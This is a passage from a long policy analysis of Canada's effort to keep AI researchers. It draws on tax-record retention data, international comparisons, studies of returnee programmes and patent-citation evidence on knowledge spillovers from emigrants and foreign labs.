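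I think the 10 percent figure was high partly by chance, because the sample was small, and that some of the fall to 3 percent was real, because other countries were adding researchers faster. The 3 percent figure comes from a larger sample and is consistent with the Carnegie Endowment's count for 2025, in which Canada had at most 2.6 percent of a much broader group of authors. Three percent is still a large share for a country with 0.5 percent of the world's population, but ministers should stop using the 10 percent figure to describe Canada's position today.

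### What a chair pays, and what it competes with

CIFAR received C$208 million for ten years, or at most C$161,000 per year for each of the 129 chairs. The true average is lower because the money also pays for other research and training at the institutes. Chairs use some of their funding to hire students and researchers, so their own income rises by even less.

Frontier labs do not publish what they pay individual researchers. The most famous figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of US$100 million. He had an interest in making Meta, a competitor, look desperate, and offers of that size can only have gone to a few people. At C$1.25 to the US dollar, the rate in McLauchlan's article, one such bonus would equal the entire budget for the first phase of Canada's strategy. Even an offer of US$1 million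 a year would be nearly eight times the ceiling for a chair.

Canada pays far more to recruit established scientists than it does for AI chairs. In August 2026 the federal government announced C$504 million over eight years for universities to hire 64 researchers from abroad, many of them from American institutions such as Harvard and MIT (The Canadian Press, *Canada recruits dozens of foreign scientists, researchers, poaching many from U.S.*, 2026). That is about C$984,000 per person per year, six times the maximum cost of an AI chair. The comparison is loose because the new posts cover all fields and the sum presumably includes laboratories and staff. But it gives some idea of what the government expects to pay to bring in a researcher rather than persuade one to stay.

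The chairs cannot match lab salaries, so if they work, they work on people who already prefer a university and might otherwise choose one in Zurich or Boston. Among the surveyed chairholders, 79 percent valued contact with the institutes and 77 percent valued contact with other chairholders. Frontier labs can also offer a dense group of good colleagues, but few foreign universities can. C$161,000 of research money is unlikely to change the decision of someone who wants a lab's salary or computers.

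Canada has kept most of the professors it funded and added more. The chairs probably helped in some cases, but nobody has shown how many. The programme's defenders can reasonably argue that it does not need many successes to justify C$21 million a year, because it pays for only about 130 chairs and Canada has three of the field's most honoured scientists.

### Where the doctoral graduates went

Canadian specialists often assume that their best students leave. The white paper *State of AI in Canada*, for example, describes Canada as losing a significant portion of its top graduates and researchers to the United States. The best evidence comes from tax records, in Statistics Canada's *Retention of science, technology, engineering, mathematics and computer science graduates in Canada* (2025).

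The statisticians searched the national file of income tax returns for everyone who earned a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree from a provincially funded institution between 2010 and 2020. They counted graduates as present in Canada in each year after graduation that they filed a return. "Canadian students" are those who were citizens or permanent residents when they graduated, and all others are international students. The study covers science, technology, engineering, mathematics and computer science (STEM) as a whole and does not separate AI.

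These are the rates for people who graduated between 2015 and 2020. The figures for year three stop with the class of 2018.

| STEM graduates who filed a Canadian tax return | Canadian, year 1 | Canadian, year 3 | International, year 1 | International, year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 91.2% | 88.9% | 67.4% | 63.6% |
| Computer and information science | 88.7% | 86.1% | 71.1% | 68.3% |
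| Doctorates | 87.5% | 83.4% | 62.6% | 54.2% |
| High-ranking universities | 86.8% | 83.5% | 59.1% | 55.6% |
| Other universities and colleges | 92.9% | 91.1% | 71.5% | 67.5% |

Most graduates stayed, but the groups closest to AI research were the least likely to stay. Among Canadian students, doctoral graduates were less likely to file a Canadian tax return than bachelor's or master's graduates, and the gap widened over time. In the 2010 to 2014 graduating cohort, 76 percent of Canadian and 44 percent of international doctoral graduates filed in year five. Graduates of selective universities were also less likely to file, particularly in computer science. Three years after graduating, 77 percent of Canadian computer scientists from high-ranking universities filed, compared with 90 percent of those from other institutions.

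Some people who don't file a tax return are still in Canada, and the records cannot separate them from emigrants, so filing rates are best read as a minimum estimate of retention. Statistics Canada found especially low filing rates among people with no Canadian earnings before they graduated, and one of its explanations is that young people without an income often don't file. This undercounting matters less for doctoral graduates than for young bachelor's graduates, since most people with a new doctorate have a job or are looking for one.

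The tax records also allow a crude version of the comparison that ISED's evaluators never made. Retention in year three improved between the two cohorts, the later of which includes the first graduates of the strategy's era. Among international students, it rose by 7.9 points both for those with STEM doctorates (from 46.3 to 54.2 percent) and for those in other subjects (from 39.5 to 47.4 percent). Retention rose less among computer science graduates, the group nearest to AI, than among graduates outside STEM, whether they were Canadian (0.8 points against 1.3) or international (5.9 against 7.9).

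Canadian students with STEM doctorates did gain 3.3 points, compared with 1.3 for Canadians outside STEM. I would not credit the AI strategy with that, because AI doctorates are a small part of the STEM total, and for the classes of 2017 and 2018 the third year after graduation fell in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic kept many people from moving. The comparison is too coarse to rule out an effect on a few hundred AI students, but it suggests that whatever kept more international graduates in Canada worked across university fields, not only those Ottawa had singled out.

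The figures for leading researchers are lower and much less reliable. MacroPolo estimated that half of the leading AI researchers who did their graduate studies in Canada were still there in 2019, and a quarter were in the United States. For 2022, Hemmadi reports 37.5 percent in Canada and 43.8 percent in the United States. These percentages match 6/16 and 7/16, which suggests that the group may have had only 16 people. If so, two people choosing differently would explain the entire drop from half.

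The tax-filing rates give a plausible estimate of how many of the 310 graduates ISED's evaluators did not trace stayed in Canada. If half were international students, and all of them behaved like STEM doctoral graduates in general, about 210 would still be filing Canadian returns three years later. The real figure could be higher because some of the 310 will have taken master's degrees, or lower because chairs tend to work at selective universities, whose students are more sought after by foreign labs. A record of each graduate's first employer would settle the question, and CIFAR or the institutes could collect it for a few hundred people a year at little cost.

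Canada keeps most of its new doctoral graduates for at least a few years, including more than half of those who came from abroad. The government has no evidence that its AI strategy caused this. The data also don't show whether the most exceptional graduates are among those who leave.

### The wider workforce

Canada had more than 140,000 AI workers in 2022-23, up 29 percent in a year, according to CIFAR's *The Impact of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2024). That increase of about 31,500 people is roughly a hundred times the number of students who graduate under the chairs each year, so the strategy's research programme can have directly supplied only a small fraction of it. The institutes' short courses reached more people, between 37,000 and 47,000 a year, but some participants were schoolteachers, and a massive online course provides much less training than a career in AI requires.

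Employers still report shortages. In ISED's survey of companies funded by the industry clusters, 37 percent (about 13 of only 34 respondents) said that attracting or keeping AI experts was a barrier to selling AI products. In the survey of the institutes' business partners, 34 percent reported a lack of skilled workers.

Canada appears to have become less attractive to skilled people in general. BCG (2026), a consultancy that tracks 221 million highly skilled professionals, found that Canada fell from the top three to seventh in its latest ranking, in a year when international moves by AI specialists dropped 12 percent worldwide. Earlier data from LinkedIn and Zeki conflict on whether Canada was gaining AI talent, and BCG's ranking does not settle the question because it covers every skilled profession.

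Tax records suggest that most ordinary technical graduates stay in Canada. Some 86 percent of Canadian computer science graduates and 68 percent of international ones were still filing returns there after three years. Statistics Canada notes that the rise in retention among international students is consistent with the growing number of permits that let them work after graduating. Retention also varies widely by home country. Among former international students with STEM degrees, 86 percent of Indians filed a return in year three, compared with 29 percent of Americans. Immigration rules and conditions in the home country seem to affect whether these graduates stay far more than research funding does. The government appears to accept part of this, since its June 2026 strategy promises highly skilled AI workers faster entry and an easier route to permanent residence alongside the new chairs.

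## Why did some countries keep more of their researchers than others?

South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, China and the United Arab Emirates have spent public money on AI researchers in different ways, so comparing them gives a rough test of what besides research grants makes researchers stay. Five countries are too few to decide among five possible causes, but the timing of events rules out some explanations.

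### South Korea

South Korea began by funding doctoral training. In 2019 the science ministry picked KAIST, Korea University and Sungkyunkwan University to run graduate schools in AI and promised them 9 billion won (about $8 million) over five years (Jun, 2019). Later plans are larger. Asia Business Daily's *8 Billion KRW per College to Foster Top AI Talent* describes a 2025 proposal for AI colleges at the country's science institutes. In 2026 the ministry put 15 billion won into ten new graduate schools that teach AI alongside another field, and it wants them to produce at least 820 graduates a year, according to Digital Today.

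The 2019 graduate school probably helped KAIST rise to third in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking, if only because funded doctoral students who publish count towards their university's total while still enrolled.

South Korea also keeps 77 percent of its conference authors, yet its officials talk about an exodus. The country lost more AI workers than it gained in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, according to a Bank of Korea study described in The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025). In 2024, about 57,000 Korean AI professionals, or 84 percent, worked at home, and about 11,000 worked abroad. The share at home was a little higher than in the conference data.

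The Bank of Korea attributes South Korea's loss of AI workers to pay. AI workers there earn about 6 percent more than other workers, compared with 25 percent more in the United States, 18 percent in Canada, and 15 percent in Britain, France and Australia. In another Bank of Korea study, which surveyed more than 2,700 scientists and engineers, 42.9 percent of those in South Korea were considering a job abroad within three years, including 70 percent of those in their twenties and thirties. Asia Business Daily's *42.9% "Considering Overseas Employment Within 3 Years"* reports that only 5.9 percent had concrete plans. Money was the main reason, since salaries abroad were about twice as high, but 61.1 percent also mentioned research networks and 48.8 percent career opportunities.

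These complaints explain why some researchers leave better than they explain why most stay. The most likely reason they stay is that South Korea has its own large technology companies, such as Samsung, SK hynix and Naver, and they can work there in Korean. Mandatory military service may also keep some men in the country, because a limited number of doctoral students can do three years of research in South Korea instead of serving about a year and a half in uniform. Neither explanation has been properly tested.

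### Singapore

Singapore's National Research Foundation set up a national programme, AI Singapore, in 2017 with up to S$150 million over five years. In its 2024 budget, the government promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, talent and industry. Between 2022 and 2025 the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking, and Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th. Singapore has about a seventh of Canada's population but employs at least as many of the conference's authors.

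Carnegie's published findings don't include a retention rate for Singapore, and one would not be very informative for a country that recruits so many of its scientists abroad. The most likely cause of Singapore's gain is that its universities teach in English, pay well by international standards and are close to China, which produces more than half of the authors at the conference.

Such a position also makes people easy to lose. China's best-known return programme selected 3,589 young scientists between 2011 and 2017. Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022) checked their web pages and CVs for *Bootstrapping Science?* and found that 3.9 percent, or about 140, had held a postdoctoral post in Singapore. Only the United States, Germany and Britain supplied more.

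### The United Kingdom and the sale of DeepMind

Britain has paid for doctorates on a larger scale than South Korea did at first. In 2019 the government announced £100 million for 16 training centres, which were to produce 1,000 AI doctoral graduates, and in 2023 it added £117 million for 12 more. Oxford has since fallen in the conference rankings, but more AI workers still move to Britain than leave, according to LinkedIn's data.

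Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the company that matters most to the British case, in London in 2010, before all this spending. Hassabis had earned his doctorate at University College London and met Legg at a neuroscience unit there. The founders sold the company to Google in 2014. Parliament did not give ministers a specific power to review takeovers of AI companies until the National Security and Investment Act of 2021.

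Britain probably would not have kept more researchers without the sale of DeepMind to Google. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and that year Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. No British investor or ministry was offering sums like that for research without a product. An independent DeepMind would probably have stayed much smaller or been sold to another buyer a few years later. Google's money kept several hundred well-paid research jobs in London, but Britain lost control over what those researchers worked on, which retention rates don't measure.

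### China's universities and employers

China has long paid scientists to return as well as training them. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) lists national schemes beginning with the Hundred Talent Program in 1994. *The Evolution of China's Foreign Talent Policy* describes the schemes that cities later added, including one that Beijing opened in 2008. But the 12-point rise in China's retention rate came between 2022 and 2025, a decade or more after the main schemes began. Carnegie suggests two causes, the number of jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules.

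DeepSeek is the best-documented of the new employers. In January 2025 this Hangzhou company released R1, a model that performed about as well on reasoning tasks as a leading OpenAI model of the time. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study from Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, examines where the company's staff came from. It looks up every author of DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that records the institutions named on a person's publications. The Hoover Institution's update (2026) covers seven papers.

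| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 (24.3%) | 80 (29.5%) |
| Core team affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |

Judging by their publications, more than half of the traceable authors had never worked or studied abroad. Most of the others had been away only briefly. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 people with American affiliations had spent only one year in the United States.

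The home-grown share is uncertain because the update could not trace 85 of the 356 authors. It would be 65 percent if all of them had stayed in China and 41 percent if none had. OpenAlex also doesn't show when someone took a degree abroad without publishing there, which makes the share too high.

Mistaken identities lower the count of researchers who never left China. Many Chinese researchers share a name, and the 2025 study's list of American affiliations includes a children's hospital, a drug company and a charity for infants, all unlikely employers of language-model engineers. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although profiles of him describe a career spent entirely in China. The core team consists of people who appear on every paper, so it should contain the same 31 people in both years. But the number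 who had never left China fell from 14 to 10, more likely because the catalogue changed than because four of them moved abroad and came back.

The Hoover Institution argues that American universities train researchers who then leave, citing the 70.3 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors who ended up in China. But nearly everyone in the sample works or has worked for a Chinese company, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. A study of Google's authors would show that most mobile Chinese researchers had stayed in America. The Carnegie sample includes both groups and still shows a large flow from China to the United States.

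The DeepSeek studies show that a company close to the frontier can hire most of its staff from its own country's universities. China's most likely advantage is therefore that it has both very large numbers of graduates and employers who can offer them ambitious work.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates had few AI researchers to keep, so it paid to bring them in from abroad. In 2019 Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a graduate school that covers its students' fees and living costs, and hired Eric Xing from Carnegie Mellon University to run it. Abu Dhabi added a state laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute, in 2020. The federal government grants ten-year residence visas to people it wants to attract and does not tax salaries.

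LinkedIn's figures and the graduate count by Prama and colleagues both show the Emirates attracting many skilled people, but neither is specific to research. The evidence that it has attracted many leading researchers is weaker, because it is not among the six largest workplaces in the conference count. Money is the most likely reason people have come. It is also the easiest one to reverse, because a foreign professor with no family in the country has little reason to stay if the funding falls.

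### Testing the causes against one another

Language and family ties can explain why one country keeps more people than another, but they change too slowly to explain a rise of 12 points in three years. They may also do much more to keep people from leaving than to bring them back. A Korean employee of Meta told Asia Business Daily that colleagues who wanted to go home for family reasons stayed in America because of the salary gap. One interview is weak evidence, but it fits this pattern.

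Pay doesn't predict which countries keep the most researchers. South Korea has the lowest premium for AI skills among the countries the central bank compared, but the second-highest retention rate in the conference data. That premium only compares AI workers with other workers in the same country, though, and the decision to emigrate depends more on the gap between salaries at home and abroad. The gap doesn't predict which country keeps the most researchers either, though it seems to decide who leaves among people already willing to move.

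American visa policy is a more plausible explanation. In 2020 the US government barred entry to graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that it linked to the military, and Chinese retention rose in the years that followed. But jobs in China probably mattered at least as much as barriers abroad. If visas were the only cause, some of the researchers shut out of America should have gone to Britain, Canada or Singapore, yet the share of Chinese-educated authors who worked in neither China nor the United States went from 11 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2025. Almost everyone who would once have gone to America seems to have stayed in China. The samples differ between the two years, so a shift of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

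The best-known American restriction came too late to affect these figures, because authors submitted their papers to the 2025 conference in May and President Trump imposed the restriction that September. It is a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main work visa for foreign graduates, when the worker is outside the United States. Officials later explained that the fee does not apply to people changing from a student visa inside the country. This exempts most foreign graduates of American universities, so the fee falls on companies that hire directly from abroad. Canadians can often avoid the H-1B through a status created by the North American trade agreement, so the fee probably does less to keep researchers in Canada than in South Korea or Britain.

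Student numbers do not yet show a broad withdrawal of Chinese students from the United States either. International enrolment in science and engineering at American institutions fell 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, but FASEB's *Washington Update* attributes this mainly to a 24 percent drop in master's students from India.

The effect of compute is the hardest to isolate, because employers that have it also tend to offer high pay and good colleagues. South Korea's gains came before its largest compute purchase, a deal for more than 260,000 chips that Nvidia announced at the end of October 2025. This suggests that a country can improve its position without a national computing build-out, though it doesn't show whether the improvement will last as frontier research gets more expensive.

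Jobs near the frontier remain the best explanation of China's rise, and older evidence supports this. Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie found in *The impact of permanent residency delays for STEM PhDs* (2020) that the growth of science in graduates' home countries had an important influence on whether they stayed in America. National income mattered only through its effect on science funding.

### Paying scientists to come back

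The most closely studied returnee scheme is China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which recruited scientists under 40 from abroad. Recruits got 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) tax-free and between 1 and 3 million yuan to start a laboratory. Of the 3,589 people selected, 3,083 (86 percent) took up the post, according to Ash and colleagues.

Scientists who declined offers from China's Young Thousand Talents program were stronger than those who accepted. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compared 73 people who declined with 339 who accepted in the first four cohorts, according to Inside Higher Ed. SCCEI's Stanford summary, *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, gives 399 acceptors. Those who declined had been publishing 2.93 papers a year, against 2.39 for those who accepted. About 89 percent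 of them already had a faculty post abroad, compared with 14 percent of the acceptors, and their annual grants were about seven times as large. The offer appealed mainly to capable people who could not yet get a laboratory of their own.

Three teams then measured how the recruits did after the move, and their answers depend on whom they compared them with.

| Study | Compared with | Recruits' output after moving |
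| --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues | Similar scientists who stayed in academia abroad | 27% more papers |
| Ash and colleagues | Similar eligible scientists without the award | A drop for three years, then a recovery; no net change over six years |
| Huang and colleagues | Similar scientists who moved to China without the award | 0.9 more papers a year, 18% more citations |
| Huang and colleagues | Similar scientists who did not move between countries | 2.1 more papers a year, 34% more citations |

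All three teams matched recruits to scientists with similar earlier records and then tracked both groups. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, searched the largest pool, 2.6 million scholars, but found a suitable unfunded mover for only about a third of the 1,563 recruits and no obvious match for the best ones.

Much of the gain came from resources. Recruits published 2.4 times as many last-author papers as their peers abroad, and in most sciences the last author is the head of the laboratory. When Shi and colleagues controlled for funding and team size, the ratio fell to 1.4. Huang and colleagues found larger benefits in fields that need expensive equipment, which they say include computer science, and smaller benefits in mathematics.

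Ash and colleagues also found that researchers in the departments that recruits joined, who received no award themselves, each published about 0.6 more papers in the long run. These researchers reported no extra grants, and the effect was stronger when the recruit had a foreign doctorate, so the draft attributes it to knowledge that recruits brought with them. The extra papers appeared in good journals but not in the top tenth.

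No team measured how many recruits would have come home anyway, but hundreds of comparable scientists moved to China without the award, which suggests that the number was not small. The studies also cover natural scientists and engineers who returned before 2019, mostly to universities. AI researchers today can instead join companies in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

### Service obligations and fast visas

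A bonded scholarship pays for someone's studies in return for a period of work. Foreign students who accept Singapore's tuition grant must work for a Singapore-based employer for three years after graduating, and the Chinese state requires many of the students it sends abroad to return for two years. A bond almost automatically raises retention while it lasts, so its value depends on whether people stay when it ends and whether it damages their work in the meantime.

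Kahn and MacGarvie studied whether having to return home harms researchers' work, using an American rule that obliges foreign Fulbright scholars to go home after their degrees. They compared these scholars with similar foreign graduates who were free to stay. Those who returned to poorer countries produced much less influential research than they would have in the United States, while those who returned to rich countries did about as well. A bond requiring scientists to return to Canada, Britain or South Korea would therefore probably not ruin a good scientist's career.

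A bond might not hold the best researchers, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctorate costs the state $300,000 and the graduate can repay it to escape the bond. A lab that pays $1 million a year could cover this with less than four months' salary. Bonds work better on people with ordinary outside offers, a weakness shared by the Young Thousand Talents programme.

Visa delays can make foreign graduates less likely to stay. In Kahn and MacGarvie's 2020 study, the share of Chinese doctoral graduates who stayed in the United States fell by 2.4 percentage points for each extra year they had to wait for permanent residence. Among Indian graduates facing waits of at least five and a half years, the share was 8.9 points lower. A country that grants residence in months should therefore keep somewhat more, but not dramatically more, of its foreign graduates than one that takes years.

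Attracting people from abroad with a visa is harder. In July 2023 Canada offered open work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas, and applicants filled the quota within two days. That shows many people wanted the option of leaving, but not how many moved. Over the past two years, China has introduced a visa for scientists and generous grants. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) contrasts these efforts with Carnegie's 30-to-1 ratio of Chinese researchers in America to American ones in China. That ratio is a poor test of the new visa because it counts people who moved long before the visa existed.

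### What a small country can change

A small country can respond quickly when the United States shuts people out, though it cannot change American salaries, American visa law, or how useful its own language is abroad. Park (2025), in *Korea to launch ‘national scientists' program to curb AI talent exodus*, describes a South Korean plan to bring in 2,000 foreign scientists by 2030 and make it easier for international students to settle. The plan addresses South Korea's weakness, which is that few researchers arrive from abroad.

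Governments and universities also control many of the rules that researchers complain about. In Korea, these include seniority-based pay and the retirement age. Professors near retirement find it hard to take on doctoral students, and some accept offers abroad. Seoul National University and POSTECH have responded by raising the age limit from 65 to 70. APARC's *Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future* counts 56 professors who left Seoul National University for foreign posts in four years, so keeping even ten of them would have made a noticeable difference.

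Small countries can also afford start-up grants and laboratory budgets, which the Chinese studies suggest matter most to scientists in their thirties who don't yet run a group. An established professor with a good laboratory in Boston costs much more to recruit.

The presence of employers near the frontier is the best-supported cause, and the one a small country can do least about. South Korea took decades to build its technology companies, and China had an enormous home market. Most middle powers that want frontier research jobs within a few years have to invite foreign companies to provide them, as London has done with Google since 2014.

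## What does a country gain when foreign labs hire its researchers?

A foreign lab that hires a country's researchers can move them to its headquarters or employ them at an office it opens near them. People complain about both as lost talent, but a researcher who works at a local office still pays taxes at home and may still teach there. One deal can lead to both outcomes. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a small company that had grown out of his laboratory at the University of Toronto, and he joined Google with two of his graduate students. The students moved to California, but Hinton continued to work partly in Toronto, and four years later Google opened a research lab there around him.

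### What emigrants send back

Economists call a benefit from research that reaches people who did not pay for it a knowledge spillover. Emigrants can produce one by telling old colleagues what people abroad are working on, but it is unclear whether that makes up for their absence. Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues tested this on Indian inventors in *Brain drain or brain bank?* (2011).

Conversations leave no record, so the study uses patents, which list the earlier patents they build on and their inventors' names and places of residence. A citation is weak evidence that knowledge passed from one person to another. The team took 831 US patents, applied for between 1981 and 2000, whose inventors all lived in India. For each earlier patent that these cited, the team looked for a control patent from the same year and narrow technology class. Without controls, a Bangalore software firm's citations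 to Indians in California would prove little, because so much software comes from California anyway. To identify emigrants, the team collected surnames from the phone books of four Indian cities and looked for inventors with those names living abroad. In a phone survey, 97 percent of people with such names said they were of Indian origin.

If location and origin made no difference, about half of the patents in every group would be real citations and half would be controls.

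| Where the earlier patent came from | Share that were real citations | Premium over strangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An inventor living in India | 89% | 81% |
| An Indian emigrant | 56% | 14% |
| Anyone else | 49% | – |

Neighbours were much more useful than emigrants. The study turns this into a verdict on emigration with a simple model of the knowledge that reaches one inventor in India:

K = Zf + (N − D − 1)(1 + γ)f + D(1 + δ)f

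An Indian inventor has a chance f of learning from a foreign stranger. That chance is higher by a proportion γ (0.81) for a neighbour and δ (0.14) for an emigrant. When one more person leaves, the knowledge available to each inventor who stays, K, changes by (δ − γ)f, so those inventors gain only if an emigrant is more useful to them than a neighbour. India as a whole gains only if δ exceeds roughly 1 + 2γ plus the number of foreign inventors for every Indian one. This threshold is higher because the person who left no longer receives any knowledge at home.

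No data could have met that second threshold, because real citations make up half of the sample by design. Even if every emigrant patent were a real citation, δ would be only about 1.04. The finding that neighbours matter more than emigrants comes from the evidence, but the finding that India as a whole cannot gain from emigration follows largely from the method.

The results differ for the most important inventions, the 38 Indian patents that later received at least 12 citations. Every earlier patent by an emigrant in the sample was one that these patents actually cited, while patents by neighbours were not clearly more likely to be cited than patents by strangers. A small share of patents accounts for most of the total value, so this could matter a great deal, but it could also be a fluke. If emigrants were as common in this group as in the full sample, the result rests on about 15 patents.

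The people who left were also unusually good. Patents by inventors who later emigrated received 18 citations on average, compared with 2.4 for the rest. The first group includes only 22 patents, but the difference supports the worry that a country loses its best people first.

Two studies of job moves suggest that knowledge flows back to the places and firms that people leave. *Gone but not forgotten* (Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, 2006) found that knowledge flows to an inventor's former location were about 50 percent greater than if the inventor had never lived there. Much of the effect came through institutions, such as a shared employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (Rosenkopf and Corredoira, 2010) found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them.

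Much of this may not apply to AI in a country like Canada. In computing and communications, the closest category in the Indian data, neither neighbours nor emigrants had a clear advantage over strangers. The estimates are rough because the category contains only 105 Indian patents, but they are consistent with ideas in the field already crossing borders easily. AI researchers usually post papers online before a conference or journal publishes them, so a student in Edmonton can read them on the same day as one at Stanford. That reduces the value of having contacts nearby or abroad.

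India in the 1990s was also far from the technological frontier, and its inventors had few foreign contacts apart from emigrants. Canadian AI researchers often write papers with Americans. An emigrant contact probably adds less for them, and they lose more when a strong local colleague leaves.

Patents are also a poor record of what AI researchers learn from each other. Patent examiners add some of the citations, and Agrawal and colleagues mention a survey of inventors in which only about a quarter of the answers pointed to a clear spillover and half pointed to none. The most valuable knowledge in AI, such as how to keep a training run going across thousands of chips or which data to leave out, often appears in neither patents nor papers.

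One detail of the Indian study does seem relevant to frontier labs. Inventors at multinationals in India were especially likely to cite people of Indian origin at their company's foreign sites. The emigrants' knowledge came back to India, but it stayed inside the company.

### When the lab opens nearby

The case for welcoming a foreign lab depends on knowledge spreading more easily over short distances. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) pioneered the method that the Indian study uses. It found that patents citing an American patent came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the cited patent more often than control patents did. The effect was strongest within a metropolitan area and faded with time.

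The result depends on how closely the control patents match. In 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean compared patents within much narrower technology classes, and the local effect inside the United States disappeared. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, repeated both tests on far larger samples. For patents from 1976, they found the same result as Thompson and Fox-Kean. But for patents granted in 1986, 1996 and 2006, distance mattered at every geographic level even under the strictest matching, and the effect grew over time, even as the internet spread.

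It is less clear that firms cite nearby patents because they learn from them. In *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017) use citations that probably involved no learning from the cited patent to argue that something other than learning produces the local pattern. They accept that local spillovers may well exist, but doubt that patent citations can capture them. A government can therefore be fairly confident that firms cite their neighbours, but much less confident that a foreign lab will teach local firms anything.

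A large research employer may help a city in other ways. Agrawal and Cockburn (2002), in *University Research, Industrial R&D, and the Anchor Tenant Hypothesis*, compare such a firm to the department store that brings customers to the smaller shops in a mall. They suggest that local industry makes more use of local university research when such a firm is nearby, though they call their results preliminary. Agrawal, Cockburn and colleagues (2013), in *Why are some regions more innovative than others?*, found that American metropolitan areas produced more patents when large and small firms operated side by side. They attribute this partly to employees who leave a large firm to develop ideas unrelated to its main business.

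*Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D* (Babina and Howell, 2024) gives more direct evidence of such departures. When companies increased their research spending, more of their employees left to join the founding teams of start-ups. These start-ups tended to be in a different industry from the employer, which suggests they used ideas the employer did not want.

Startups founded by former lab researchers are the most promising of the local effects, because they don't depend on the lab sharing anything. The lab only has to train people and leave some of their ideas unused. But the founders have to stay, and they need local investors and customers, and Canada is weak on both. ISED's evaluators reported that 62 percent of venture capital there was foreign in 2022-23, and that only 4.7 percent of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2024.

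### The labs that came to Canada

Google, DeepMind and Facebook all set up AI labs in Canada within a year of one another. An assessment of Canada's AI strategy by the consultancy Accenture lists their labs as the key research investments of 2017, though Google had announced its Montreal group a little earlier.

| Lab | Announced | First leaders | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Montreal | November 2016 | Hugo Larochelle, who had been at Twitter in the United States | Larochelle left in 2025 to become scientific director of Mila |
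| Google, Toronto | 2017 | Geoffrey Hinton | Hinton resigned in May 2023 |
| DeepMind, Edmonton | July 2017 | Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski of the University of Alberta | DeepMind closed the lab in January 2023 |
| Facebook, Montreal | September 2017 | Joelle Pineau of McGill University | Pineau left in 2025 and joined Cohere |

Three of the four labs Canada had attracted belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the list includes only two separate companies. Alphabet merged its two AI research arms in April 2023.

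The labs came to Canada for scientists it had recruited long before it had an AI strategy. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, Yoshua Bengio took up his post in Montreal in 1993 and Sutton arrived in Alberta in 2003. The federal government announced its strategy in March 2017, after Google had chosen Montreal and four months before DeepMind chose Edmonton. The new money may have reassured the companies, but it cannot have produced the scientists they wanted. The older grants that had supported those scientists deserve more of the credit.

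Alberta graduates who went to work for DeepMind probably made the company more willing to open an office in Edmonton, though a count of departures would have recorded each of them as a loss to Canada. Nearly a dozen already worked there when DeepMind announced the office, its first outside Britain. One was David Silver, who earned his doctorate in Alberta and then led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

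Canada gained tax revenue from having the jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab employs 50 researchers in Toronto at C$600,000 a year each, and that they pay about 45 percent of this in income tax. Governments would collect C$13.5 million a year, nearly two-thirds of what the federal government gives CIFAR annually for its chairs, research and training. If the same 50 people had moved to California, Canada would have collected nothing. But for anyone who would otherwise have worked for a Canadian employer, the gain is only the tax on the difference in pay.

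Several of the labs' staff later founded companies. The most valuable is Cohere, started in Toronto in 2019. Its three founders included Nick Frosst, who had worked with Hinton at Google's Toronto lab, and Aidan Gomez, a former Google intern. During his internship in 2017, Gomez co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Marc Bellemare, who had led research at Google's Montreal group, co-founded Reliant AI, which has offices in Montreal and Berlin. Former DeepMind researchers in Edmonton started Artificial Agency, which makes AI characters for video games, in the year DeepMind left the city.

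A country can also benefit when a foreign lab closes, as with the Edmonton company. Raquel Urtasun ran Uber's research lab in Toronto until Uber sold its self-driving business, and then founded Waabi, a self-driving truck company in the same city. Researchers don't necessarily leave when a foreign lab does, particularly if they have families and university posts in the city.

A handful of start-ups is a small gain, and nobody knows how many the same people would have founded without working at a foreign lab. Accenture reports that more than 45 companies had invested in AI research labs in Canada, and that foreign direct investment in information and communications technology grew by 50 percent between 2017 and 2019. These figures show that companies were interested but not how much the strategy contributed, because demand for AI research was growing almost everywhere in those years.

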